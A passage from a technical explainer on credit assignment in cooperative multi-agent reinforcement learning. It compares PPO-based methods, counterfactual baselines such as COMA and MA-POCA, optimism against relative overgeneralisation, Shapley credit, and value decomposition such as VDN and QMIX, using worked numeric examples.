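where $B_i$ is the largest possible size of the gradient of agent $i$'s log-probability, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference, up or down, that any one agent's action can make relative to its average action. In the ten-agent example both are 1/2 and there is only one step, so the bound is 9 × 1/16 = 9/16, exactly the true value.

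The bound grows linearly with the number of agents only if $\epsilon$ stays fixed. It grows with the square of $\epsilon$, so a few agents whose actions can ruin the team's result may create more noise than many agents with small effects. If each action affects every teammate's reward, $\epsilon$ may grow with the team.

IPPO's advantage estimate is noisier than the one Kuba and colleagues analyze. They assume critics that give exact values, whereas IPPO calculates its advantage from the sampled team reward, which also varies with the teammates' random actions. A local critic does not remove this noise. A counterfactual baseline can remove most of it because it depends on what the teammates did, and the excess in the bound then no longer grows with the number of agents.

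Experiments suggest that the noise matters for PPO in practice. When Kuba and colleagues gave multi-agent PPO a baseline designed to minimise the variance, the gradient's size fluctuated less on all eight tasks they measured. On the StarCraft map 3s_vs_5z, the standard deviation of the gradient's size fell from 0.067 to 0.022. It fell by about 40% on a task with 27 agents, but by only about 3% to 9% on simulated robots with two to six agents. The win rate on one hard map rose from zero to 90%. Their PPO did not use generalised advantage estimation, so these gains may not fully carry over to standard MAPPO.

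### When the average itself misleads

In the climbing game, a team can learn the wrong actions even when its advantages are perfectly accurate. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the game as a test for learning teams. Agents A and B each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the table.

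| | B's first action | B's second action | B's third action | A's average if B chooses at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's first action | **11** | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| A's second action | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| A's third action | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |
| B's average if A chooses at random | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | |

The highest reward is 11, which the agents receive when both choose their first action. But if B chooses uniformly at random, A's first action gives an average reward of (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3. The average over all of A's actions is −3.4, so A's first action has an advantage of −2.9 and its third an advantage of +7.1. B is in the same position. The policy gradient therefore makes each agent less likely to choose its first action, which is the correct update given how the other agent currently behaves. Collecting more samples would give a more precise estimate of the −6.3 average but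 would not reverse the update.

Both agents then move towards their third actions, which together pay 5. While A chooses its third action, B does better by switching to its second, which raises the payoff to 6. Once B chooses its second action, A does better by switching to its own second, which raises the payoff to 7. They stop there because a change by either agent alone would lower the payoff. Claus and Boutilier observed this sequence in agents that each learned the average value of their own actions.

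Both agents would have to change together to return to the first action. A's first action becomes its best choice only if B plays its own first action in more than 77% of rounds. If B mostly plays its second action and only occasionally explores its first, it stays far below that threshold.

This failure, known as relative overgeneralisation, occurs when agents settle on actions that work reasonably well with many teammate actions and miss a better combination that requires a precise match. The penalty game in Papoudakis and colleagues' benchmark poses the same problem.

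Knowing the whole payoff table does not help by itself. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that observed each other's actions and learned a separate value for every joint action. These agents performed much like the others, because they still judged their own actions by averaging over the teammate's behaviour. A centralised critic has the same limitation. It can learn that both agents choosing the first action gives a reward of 11, but each agent's policy gradient still averages over the teammate's current behaviour.

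PPO also fails in the climbing game. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested several methods on episodes of 25 rounds, where the best possible return was 275. MAPPO and the sequential variant HAPPO both scored 175, or 7 per round, and a related method scored 150. Two methods designed to improve exploration, one of them a version of MAPPO with noise added to its advantages, also scored 175. Random exploration varies each agent's actions, but it rarely makes both agents change together for long enough.

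### Ignoring bad news about an action

One remedy is to make the agents optimistic about their teammates. If an action sometimes leads to an excellent result, its failures may be due to the teammates' mistakes, and the teammates may improve. Zhao and colleagues make only one change to MAPPO's objective, which is to replace every negative advantage with zero. An action's probability still falls when the probabilities of other actions rise, but the algorithm never lowers it directly.

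In the climbing game, this change removes the initial push away from the best outcome. With random policies and a baseline of −3.4, the average clipped advantages of A's three actions are 6.0, 4.6 and 7.1. The first action is now close to the overall average of 5.9, so its probability barely changes at first. As the team improves, the baseline rises. When it reaches 5, payoffs of 11, 7 and 6 have clipped advantages of 6, 2 and 1, and all other payoffs have zero. The payoff of 11 is rare, but it gives by far the strongest signal as long as both agents still try their first action.

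The modified algorithm reached 275 in the climbing game and the full 250 in the penalty game at every penalty tested. In a box-pushing task with a penalty for pushing alone, it reached the best possible return of 1.6, while MAPPO scored 0. Across 19 tasks with simulated robots and in Overcooked, Zhao and colleagues report that it beat strong baselines on 13 and matched them on the rest. They attribute the gains to reducing relative overgeneralisation, but the robot and cooking experiments do not isolate that effect.

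Discarding negative advantages slowed early learning on the simulated robots, because the update ignored part of each batch. A milder version multiplies negative advantages by a factor between 0 and 1 instead of removing them. On a simulated cheetah with six agents, results improved steadily as the factor decreased, but in one Overcooked kitchen a factor of 0.8 worked as well as 0.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give optimism a mathematical form. Instead of the average payoff, their version scores an action by

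$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta Q}\right]$$

where the average is over the teammates' actions. The exponential gives high payoffs extra weight, and $\beta$ sets how much. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the score becomes the ordinary average. With $\beta = 0.2$ and a random teammate, A's three actions in the climbing game score 6.0, 2.6 and 4.3, so the first action comes out on top. B's score 6.0, 4.5 and 2.3. With $\beta$ below about 0.125, A would still prefer its third action, so the amount of optimism needs tuning.

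The main danger is that the same formula treats a reward that varies because the environment is random like one that varies because a teammate is still learning. Suppose one action gives 11 or −30 with equal probability and another always gives 5. With $\beta = 0.2$, the random action scores about 7.5, higher than the safe one, although its average reward is −9.5 and no teammate can improve it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their method and leave random rewards to future work.

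Optimism can also fail when several joint solutions are equally good. In the penalty game, two combinations of actions each give a reward of 10. Claus and Boutilier tested agents that judged each action by the reward it would bring if the teammate chose the best matching action. These agents did poorly because each could aim for a different combination. Weighting the best match by the teammate's likelihood of choosing it solved the problem in their test, but this requires agents to observe and predict each other's choices, which ordinary PPO agents do not do.

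### Hidden gifts

In the games above, the reward arrives immediately. When it comes later and depends on an action that a teammate cannot see, noise and relative overgeneralisation can combine. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a small task to study this. Two agents move around a four-by-four grid, and each has its own locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its door, and both earn a further 1 if both doors are open within 150 steps. To earn this shared reward, the first agent to use the key must drop it so that the other can pick it up.

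Each agent sees only the nine squares around it. When an agent finds the key on the floor, it cannot tell whether a teammate dropped it or nobody has touched it yet, which makes dropping the key a "hidden gift".

The second agent earns 1.5 for finding the key and opening its door, while the first earned only 0.5 for the same actions. The extra 1 is partly spurious, since it depended on a drop that the second agent may never have seen. Once the first agent has opened its own door, it loses nothing by dropping the key, but it gains only if its teammate then finds the key and uses it correctly, which an untrained teammate rarely does. If it drops the key before opening its door, it can miss out on its own 0.5. An agent that cannot distinguish early drops from later ones may learn to avoid dropping the key at all.

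Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, including MAPPO, IPPO and plain policy gradients with a critic but no PPO clipping. Each ran with ten random seeds, 32 parallel environments and networks with memory. Every algorithm ended with a lower rate of joint success than agents acting at random. They failed in different ways:

- MAPPO learned to open individual doors but almost stopped dropping the key.
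- IPPO kept dropping it, but in alternation: as one agent dropped it more often, the other did so less.
- Four methods that learn action values, including QMIX, stopped dropping the key altogether and also did badly at opening their own doors.

Even when the agents were told whether their door was open and whether they held the key, the four algorithms that were retested still did worse than random, so missing information about the door and key was not the whole problem.

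Telling each agent its own previous action made more difference. An agent with memory could then connect a later joint reward to the moment it dropped the key. Plain policy-gradient agents succeeded far more often than random ones, though results varied widely between runs. MAPPO, QMIX and COMA (which uses a counterfactual baseline) still failed. The order of events also mattered. When Malenfant and Richards gave agents their last eight actions in shuffled order, joint success fell almost to zero.

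Adding a bonus for dropping the key after opening the door made joint success rise faster. Adding a penalty for holding on to the key backfired because agents avoided picking it up at all. Removing the individual reward, so that agents earned only the joint one, severely reduced success. The small individual rewards were therefore useful as a first step, even though the agents did not learn to share from them.

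Malenfant and Richards raise only as a possibility that PPO's clipping prevents agents from learning to share, and their comparison does not isolate clipping. The plain policy-gradient agents used a different network, optimiser and learning rate. The MAPPO runs made 15 passes over each batch, which Yu and colleagues found harmful on hard tasks, and used a randomness bonus of 0.0001, a hundredth of a common starting value. Such a small bonus could itself explain why agents stopped trying to drop the key. PPO did learn a single-agent version with one key and one door, so it failed only when agents had to share.

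For the plain policy-gradient agents, Malenfant and Richards propose a correction term. The joint reward depends on the teammate's policy, which changes with every update, so they add an estimate of how the joint objective responds to that change:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(o_i, a_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i) + \nabla_{\theta_i} \nabla_{\theta_j} J_c\; \Psi_j\right]$$

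Here $o_i$ is agent $i$'s observation, $J_c$ is the part of the objective that comes from the joint reward, and $\Psi_j$ is a scaling factor based on the teammate's action probabilities. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. A simpler version, called self-correction, uses the agent's own policy in place of the teammate's, so it doesn't require access to the teammate's network. However, the developer must be able to separate the joint reward from the individual ones.

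Over 26,000 episodes, agents reached fairly high rates of joint success with or without the correction. The correction mainly made results more consistent, and self-correction gave the lowest variance. It was also steadier than learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), an established method that anticipates a teammate's next update. When the researchers reversed the sign of the self-correction term, the agents competed for the key and joint success fell, which suggests that the term affects sharing.

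The mathematical case is weaker than the experimental one. The 2025 version's scaling factor uses the gradient of the teammate's log-probability, while the published version uses the log-probability itself. The experiments cover only one small task with two agents, and none of them adds the term to PPO. For a PPO team with a similar problem, it is easier to start by including each agent's previous action in its input, reducing the number of passes over each batch and raising the randomness bonus.

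## Judging an agent by what would have happened had it acted otherwise

PPO with a team reward scores every agent by the whole team's result, so each agent's score depends partly on its teammates' luck. To remove that luck, an algorithm can compare the real result with the one the team would have got if this agent alone had acted differently. Researchers worked on this idea long before PPO existed. Their methods differ in which alternative action they compare against and in how they estimate its result.

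### Difference rewards

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer studied what reward to give each member of a large group so that the whole group does well. They wanted a reward with two properties. An action that raises the agent's own reward should also raise the team's, and the agent's reward should depend mostly on its own action. The plain team reward has only the first property. Wolpert and Tumer compare the team reward to stock options, which give every employee a reason to help the company, although in a large company hardly anyone can see how their own work affects the share price.

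A difference reward has the first property and comes much closer to the second. It is the team reward minus the reward the team would have received if agent $i$ had taken a default action $c_i$:

$$D_i = R(s, a) - R(s, (a_{-i}, c_i))$$

Here $a_{-i}$ denotes the teammates' actions. If agent $i$ changes its action, the second term stays the same because it contains only the teammates' actions and the default, so $D_i$ changes by exactly as much as the team reward. The same holds for any subtracted quantity that does not depend on the agent's own action.

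In the ten-agent example, where the reward is the number of right choices, if the default is the wrong choice, a right choice scores 1 and a wrong one 0, whatever the teammates did. The average gradient is still +1/4, but single steps contribute either 1/2 or 0. If the subtracted term is instead the average reward over the agent's own two actions, the scores are +1/2 and −1/2, and every step contributes 1/4. Wolpert and Tumer call this second version the aristocrat utility. Its reward depends on the agent's own action probabilities, so it changes whenever the agent learns, which is a drawback for agents that learn the value of each action. Wolpert and Tumer therefore often use a fixed default, and advise choosing one close to the agent's average action.

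In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had 20 agents each choose a bin for one item, with the aim of using as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with difference rewards used 3.3 bins on average, while agents with the team reward used 7.8. In a second problem, where agents chose music formats, they did much worse when the default action was to choose no format than when it was to choose all of them.

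Difference rewards have two practical limits. Computing them requires rewards for joint actions that never happened, which usually takes a resettable simulator and one extra simulation per agent. A difference reward also covers only a single step. Suppose an agent opens a door, and the team earns 10 at the next step because the door is open. The reward at the first step is 0 whether or not the agent opens the door, and the reward at the second step is 10 whatever the agent does then. Both difference rewards are zero, so the agent gets no credit for opening the door.

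### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) solves both problems by asking a critic instead of a simulator. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, train a centralised critic to predict $Q(s,a)$, the team's expected return after a joint action. Because this includes future reward, opening the door gets credit. The advantage for agent $i$ is

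$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid h_i)\, Q(s,(a_{-i}, b))$$

where $h_i$ is the agent's own history of observations and actions, and the sum runs over all the actions $b$ it could have taken. The sum is the counterfactual baseline: the expected result if the agent drew its action again while its teammates' actions stayed the same.

Suppose $K$ of an agent's nine teammates choose right and the agent chooses wrong. The team earns $K$. If the agent drew its action again, it would choose right half the time, so the baseline is $K + 1/2$. The advantage is −0.5 for every value of $K$, whereas the ordinary advantage was positive in a quarter of cases. The advantage of a right choice is always +0.5. With a perfect critic, one step gives an exact gradient whether the team has ten agents or a thousand.

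The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and returns one value for each action of the agent being judged. For five agents with ten actions each, it has 10 outputs instead of the 100,000 required to give every joint action its own output. One pass through the network gives all the values needed to compute that agent's advantage.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in small StarCraft battles, with 35 runs per method. One alternative used the same kind of critic but subtracted the ordinary state value, so comparing it with COMA isolates the effect of the baseline. The table gives average win rates at the end of training, in percent.

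| Team | Independent critics (better of two versions) | Central critic that predicts only the state value | Central critic of joint actions, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

The counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 points. The 95% confidence intervals overlap on three of the four maps, but scores were higher with the baseline on all four. None of these methods used PPO's clipping.

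The baseline reduces noise but does not change the average gradient, because it does not depend on the agent's own action. It therefore cannot fix relative overgeneralisation. In the climbing game with a random teammate, COMA gives A's first action an advantage of +17.3 when B also chooses its first action, −24.3 when B chooses its second and −1.7 when B chooses its third. The average is −2.9, the same as without the baseline, so A still learns to avoid the action the best team would use.

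### Putting the advantage into PPO

PPO can use a counterfactual advantage $A_i$ if it replaces the shared advantage $\hat{A}$ in MAPPO's clipped objective. The algorithm computes $A_i$ using the action probabilities of the policy that collected the batch, and keeps it fixed during all passes over that batch.

Suppose an agent made the wrong choice, to which its policy gave a probability of 0.5, while seven of its nine teammates chose right. The shared advantage is 7 − 5 = +2. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, this sample pushes the probability of the wrong choice up until it reaches 0.6. The counterfactual advantage of −0.5 pushes it down until it reaches 0.4. Standardising the counterfactual advantages also helps, because +0.5 and −0.5 become +1 and −1 for any team size, whereas the agent's own share of a standardised team advantage shrinks as the team grows.

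In PPO, a baseline leaves the average update exactly unchanged only in the first gradient step. After that, the sign of each advantage determines whether the objective goes flat when the probability ratio gets too high or when it gets too low. A different baseline can flip that sign and so change which samples PPO clips.

### The baseline with the least noise

COMA removes the noise from teammates' choices, but some noise from the agent's own random choice remains. Suppose an agent in the ten-agent task has learned to choose correctly 90% of the time. COMA then scores a correct choice +0.1 and a wrong one −0.9. The derivatives of the log-probability are also +0.1 and −0.9, so the two choices contribute 0.01 and 0.81 to the gradient. The average is 0.09, but most of it comes from the rare wrong choices.

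Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline that minimises this noise. Let $w(b)$ be the squared length of the gradient of the log-probability of action $b$. Since no baseline changes the average gradient, the variance is smallest when the average of $w(b)\,(Q - \text{baseline})^2$ is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$b^*(s, a_{-i}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi_i}\left[w(b)\, Q(s,(a_{-i}, b))\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi_i}\left[w(b)\right]}$$

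This is COMA's baseline with extra weight on actions with large gradients. For the agent that is right 90% of the time, the scores become +0.9 and −0.1, and both choices contribute 0.09 to the gradient.

Computing the gradient for every weight in a large network would be expensive, so Kuba and colleagues use the gradient with respect to the network's final outputs. For a policy that chooses among separate actions through the usual softmax function, this gives

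$$w(b) = 1 + \sum_{k} \pi_i(k)^2 - 2\,\pi_i(b)$$

Rare actions therefore get more weight than they do in COMA. In one of the paper's examples, a policy has probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for three actions with values of 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 11.7, and the optimal one is about 43.7. Using the optimal baseline cuts the variance by about a third, from roughly 1,020 to 670. For continuous actions, the algorithm has to approximate the baseline by sampling alternative actions.

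In Kuba and colleagues' experiments, this baseline steadied PPO's gradients and kept training from failing on one hard StarCraft map. It also raised returns on most of their simulated robots, with the largest gain on a cheetah that six agents control. Each result comes from five seeds. They compared it with a version of PPO in which all agents share one advantage, so the experiments do not show how much of the gain COMA's simpler baseline would have achieved.

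The same researchers added the optimal baseline to COMA itself. On three easy StarCraft maps, training became steadier and reached higher rewards.

### Agents that leave before the end

An agent that sacrifices itself for the team is hard to credit because its experience ends before the reward arrives. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this posthumous credit assignment. The usual solution gives the agent a placeholder observation until the episode ends, such as the zeros that Yu and colleagues use. This wastes memory and makes the critic's task harder. In a small test, Cohen and colleagues trained networks to average a varying number of inputs, and an ordinary network needed more examples as the number of placeholders grew.

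Multi-agent posthumous credit assignment (MA-POCA) uses a critic with attention, a network component that can process a list of any length, so the critic can take input from only the agents active at each step. If an agent leaves at step 20 and the team succeeds at step 50, the return for step 20 still reflects that success because it includes the later team rewards and the critic's predictions for the remaining agents.

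MA-POCA also estimates the counterfactual baseline in a simpler way. A second network receives the teammates' observations and actions, but only the observation of the agent in question, and learns to predict the return. Since it cannot see that agent's action, its best prediction is the average over the actions the agent might take. The advantage is

$$A_i = \text{sampled return} - \text{predicted return without agent } i\text{'s action}$$

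The sampled return combines real rewards with value predictions from later steps, as in generalised advantage estimation. The algorithm doesn't have to evaluate each alternative action, so it also works for continuous actions. Cohen and colleagues clip updates to the policy, the critic and the baseline network, as in PPO.

Experiments compared MA-POCA with COMA and single-agent PPO on four tasks, with ten seeds each. In one task, an agent must run into a dragon, which removes both of them but leaves a key that the teammates need to escape. PPO agents learned to use the key but also learned to avoid the dragon, so they succeeded only when one of them ran into it by accident, about half the time. COMA eventually found the best solution, and MA-POCA found it much faster. On the two tasks where no agents leave or join, MA-POCA was only slightly faster than COMA.

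PPO converged to a worse solution in all four tasks, but the comparison favours the other methods. Each PPO agent had a local critic and received none of the rewards that came after it was removed. MAPPO with placeholders for dead agents would have been a stronger baseline.

### When either of two agents would have been enough

Comparing the outcome with and without one agent can miss contributions that overlap. Ayvaz, Cheng and Hao (2023), in *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, train simulated road users to provoke crashes with a self-driving car. They start from the principle that an agent should get no share of the reward if removing it would not change the outcome. This makes sense for a car far from the accident. It makes less sense when either of two agents could have caused the crash alone, because removing just one would not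 change the outcome and so neither would get any reward.

Suppose a team earns 1 if at least one of two agents presses a button, and both press it. The team would still have earned 1 if only one of them had pressed it. This leave-one-out comparison therefore gives each agent a credit of 0, although together they earned the whole reward.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, imagines the agents joining one at a time and averages what each adds over all possible orders. Whoever comes first adds 1, and whoever comes second adds 0. Each agent comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2. For $n$ agents, the formula is

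$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

where $N$ is the whole team, $S$ is any group without agent $i$, and $v(S)$ is the reward when the agents in $S$ act as they did and the others take a default action. The shares always add up to the team's total gain. Leave-one-out credit can also add up to too much: if the team needs both agents to press, it gives each of them 1, while the Shapley value again gives each 1/2.

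However, a fair share can be a poor training signal. Suppose every press also reduces the team's reward by 0.1, so one press earns the team 0.9 and two presses earn 0.8. When both agents press, each has a Shapley value of ½(0.9) + ½(0.8 − 0.9) = 0.4, and an agent that does not press gets 0. Agents that maximise their own Shapley values therefore both press, and the team earns 0.1 less than it would with one press. The leave-one-out credit for the second press is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, which correctly discourages it. The credit of 0 in the original example is also correct, because an extra press makes no difference once a teammate has pressed. But if the teammate never fails during training, this credit gives an agent no reason to learn to press as a backup.

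The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because ten agents can form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and 30 can form more than a billion. Averaging over randomly sampled orders gives an estimate with fewer evaluations. In the button example, each order gives an agent either 0 or 1, so an average over 100 orders typically has an error of about 0.05. Not counting the empty group and the full team, 100 orders take at most about 2,900 evaluations for 30 agents. For ten agents, they take up to 900, only slightly fewer than the exact calculation.

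*Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing the groups. It trains teams whose size varies and whose members may include agents outside the algorithm's control. The critic's training incorporates the rules that define the Shapley value, such as the rule that the shares add up to the team's value. The method generally outperformed POAM, an extension of IPPO for the same problem, on particle and StarCraft tasks. However, its derivation assumes that groups of different sizes correspond to returns over different numbers of time steps, and better scores do not show that the resulting credits match exact Shapley values.

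*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses Shapley values in PPO to divide credit among one agent's successive actions rather than among teammates. For each sampled set of actions to replace, the estimator simulates an alternative episode and updates the credit for every action, so computation grows linearly with the episode's length. The estimates converge to the true values as the number of samples increases. On small test problems with delayed or random rewards, the method learned where established ones were much slower or failed, though it also needed a special way of replaying important parts of past episodes.

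Li and colleagues prove that dividing the reward this way leaves the best policy unchanged for a single agent, which collects all the shares and so still maximises their total. The result does not carry over to a team in which each agent maximises its own share, because an agent may raise its share at the team's expense, as in the button example with costs.

### How accurate the critic must be

A critic can predict the team's return well and still be too inaccurate for counterfactual credit. In a team of 100 agents that choose at random, the average reward is 50, and changing one agent's choice changes the reward by 1. A critic with errors of 5%, or 2.5 points, predicts the total well. But if it overestimates the reward for an agent's wrong choice by slightly more than 1 and does not overestimate the reward for the right one, the wrong choice gets a positive advantage.

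The critic must also estimate the value of joint actions that the team has rarely or never tried. COMA weights each alternative by its probability, so a bad prediction for a rare action has little effect on the baseline. The optimal baseline relies more on predictions for rare actions. In Kuba and colleagues' example, the two actions with a probability of 0.1 together receive about 86% of the weight, compared with 20% in COMA.

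Errors in the critic affect COMA and MA-POCA differently. COMA takes both the result and the baseline from the critic, so any error that is the same for all of an agent's actions cancels out. An error that differs between actions biases the gradient, and more data from the same critic does not average it out. MA-POCA subtracts the baseline from a sampled return, so errors in the baseline add noise but no bias to the plain policy gradient. The noise can still be substantial. For 100 agents, the ordinary advantage of a wrong choice has a standard deviation of 5, and a baseline that is typically off by 3 reduces this only to about 3.

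In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) argue that COMA's critic is hard to train because its targets depend partly on its own changing predictions. They suggest learning the immediate reward instead, which is an ordinary prediction problem with fixed targets. Their algorithm computes a difference reward at each step, using the average reward over the agent's own actions as the baseline, and adds these up over the episode. They report that it can significantly outperform other policy-gradient methods, especially in larger teams.

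But their proof that this leaves the average gradient unchanged has a gap. It treats the whole baseline as independent of the agent's current action, although the terms for later steps depend on states that the action influenced. The open door is a counterexample, because every difference reward is zero even though opening the door raises the team's return by 10. The method is therefore safest when an action affects the reward immediately and has little influence on later states.

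Computation is a smaller obstacle than accuracy. The input to COMA's critic grows linearly with the number of agents, and the critic must run once per agent at every step, so the total computation grows faster than the team. An attention critic that compares every pair of agents also needs more computation in large teams. Foerster and colleagues found that, in larger teams, the difficulty of exploration limited COMA more than its central critic did.

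### Why COMA often loses to MAPPO

COMA has performed poorly compared with MAPPO, even though it assigns credit more precisely. In Papoudakis and colleagues' 2021 benchmark, it was among the weakest algorithms on most tasks and well behind MAPPO. Kuba and colleagues tested COMA only on easy StarCraft maps because it performs badly on the harder ones. Yu and colleagues' MAPPO won most of its battles on those harder maps.

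COMA and MAPPO differ in more than their baselines, so these results do not show that counterfactual baselines are harmful. MAPPO clips its updates and reuses each batch for several passes, while the original COMA does neither. COMA's critic also has to learn the value of joint actions, whereas MAPPO's critic only has to learn the value of the state. With large batches, MAPPO can also average out much of the noise from teammates. A simpler critic and a better optimiser may help more than precise credit assignment, particularly in small teams or once teammates act predictably.

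Comparisons within PPO are more favourable to counterfactual credit. Kuba and colleagues changed only the advantage and got better results on most tasks. Kapoor and colleagues report that their version of MAPPO outperformed both MAPPO and COMA. Its baseline takes the teammates' actions into account, but it also ignores rewards that an agent cannot affect, so the gain is not evidence for counterfactual credit alone.

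For a team that already trains with MAPPO, keeping PPO and replacing only the baseline is therefore the more promising experiment. MA-POCA's baseline is the easiest to add, since it needs one extra network and no list of alternative actions. A fair test would keep the batch size, number of passes over each batch and clipping range the same, and compare the final return and the variance of the advantages. If the variance hardly falls, either the baseline network is inaccurate or the noise comes mostly from something other than the teammates' current actions.

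## Splitting the team's reward or value among the agents

Some remedies divide the team's reward, or the critic's prediction of it, into one part per agent and train each agent on its own part, whereas a counterfactual baseline keeps the reward whole and changes what PPO compares it with. Many divisions add up to the right total, so a correct total doesn't show that each agent received the right credit. An agent's part is useful if it rises when the agent's own action helps the team and stays the same when only its teammates' luck changes.

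### Learning the parts from the total

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) introduced the simplest division, known as VDN. It approximates the value of a joint action by a sum:

$$Q_{tot}(h, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Each term is the output of a neural network that receives only one agent's history $h_i$ and action $a_i$. The team reward is the only reward in the training data. The algorithm adds up the networks' outputs, compares the sum with a target (the team reward plus the discounted value predicted for the next step), and passes the same error back through the sum to every network. Each network can reduce that error only by using what its own agent observed and did.

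Suppose that in the ten-agent task, where the team reward is the number of right choices, nine networks have already learned to output 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. The tenth agent chooses wrong while seven teammates choose right, so the team earns 7. The nine networks' outputs already add up to 7, so the tenth network learns to output 0 for the wrong choice. It learns the same when only three teammates choose right. In practice, all ten networks learn at once, like the coefficients of a linear regression. As in regression, if two agents always make the same choice, it is impossible to tell from the data which of them earned the reward.

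The level of each agent's value is arbitrary, because adding 3 to one network's output and subtracting 3 from another's leaves the sum unchanged. Only the differences between the values of an agent's actions carry information. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that under VDN, the joint advantage is the sum of the individual advantages if advantage is measured relative to the best action rather than the average one.

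### What QMIX adds, and what it cannot represent

VDN has no separate policy. Each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own network, and together these actions maximise the sum. QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keeps this property under a weaker condition. Raising one agent's value must never lower the team's value:

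$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

A small mixing network computes $Q_{tot}$ from the agents' values. Its weights come from other networks, called hypernetworks, which take the global state as input and apply an absolute value to their outputs so that no weight is negative. The state affects the mix only through the hypernetworks because, if it went into the mixing network directly, the non-negative weights would stop the team's value from falling when a feature of the state rises. The team needs the mixing network only during training.

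The table below shows how the two methods differ in small games where two agents each choose action A or B. Each fit has the lowest squared error its method allows when all four action combinations occur equally often.

| Payoff for both A / one of each / both B | Closest sum (VDN) | Closest monotonic mix (QMIX) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 / 8 | −1.5 / 2.5 / 6.5 | exact |
| 2 / 1 / 8 | 0 / 3 / 6 | 1.33 / 1.33 / 8 |
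| 0 / 1 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.67 / 0.67, or another fit that is equally far off |

In the first game, B is always the better action, but it is worth more when the teammate also chooses B, which a sum of the agents' separate values cannot represent. Rashid and colleagues added an earlier step in which one agent chose whether the team would play this game or one with a fixed reward of 7. VDN estimated the reward of 8 at about 6.5, so its agents chose the fixed reward of 7. QMIX learned the values almost exactly, and its agents received 8.

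Neither method can represent the payoffs of the other two games, because an agent's best action there depends on what its teammate does at the same moment. This does not always lead to bad play, since in the second game QMIX still estimates the highest payoff correctly and chooses the actions that earn it.

The third game, which gives a reward only if the agents' actions differ, is harder. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can represent this game if it requires the agents' individually best actions to always form the best joint action. If either agent's network rates one action higher, at least one of the two rewarded combinations is rated as inferior. If each network rates its two actions equally, all four combinations are rated as equally good. The proof covers VDN, QMIX and a more flexible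 successor called QPLEX.

Policy gradients can solve this game when each agent has its own policy, because the agents can learn to choose different actions. A shared policy fails if it receives the same input for both agents, because if each chooses A with probability $p$, their actions differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most $1/2$. This is another reason to give a shared network an agent identifier.

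Splitting the value also does not prevent relative overgeneralisation. When teammates explore at random, the sum of per-agent values that best fits the team's reward ranks each agent's actions by their average reward. In the climbing game, these averages lead both agents away from the payoff of 11. QMIX can weight the payoffs differently, but the climbing game is not monotonic either, and QMIX was among the algorithms that converged to the safe pair of actions in the penalty game.

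### Using a divided critic to train policies

PPO trains a separate policy, so it does not need to use the critic to find the best action. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* notes that the critic therefore does not have to meet the monotonic condition. In *FACMAC*, Peng and Rashid (2020) trained a critic with a non-monotonic mix, and their agents solved some tasks that agents trained with monotonic or undivided critics could not.

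A weighted sum offers a different benefit, because it gives each agent its own training signal. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *DOP*, use the critic

$$Q_{tot}(h, a) = \sum_i k_i(h)\, Q_i(h, a_i) + b(h), \qquad k_i(h) \ge 0$$

where $h$ contains all the agents' histories and networks produce the weights $k_i$ and the offset $b$. If this critic supplies COMA's counterfactual advantage, every teammate's term appears in both the result and the baseline and cancels out. What remains is

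$$A_i = k_i(h)\left[Q_i(h, a_i) - \sum_{c} \pi_i(c \mid h_i)\, Q_i(h, c)\right]$$

The teammates' current actions no longer appear, so random variation in those actions cannot add noise to the agent's update. The sum also saves computation because the algorithm can average each agent's part separately instead of going through all the joint actions.

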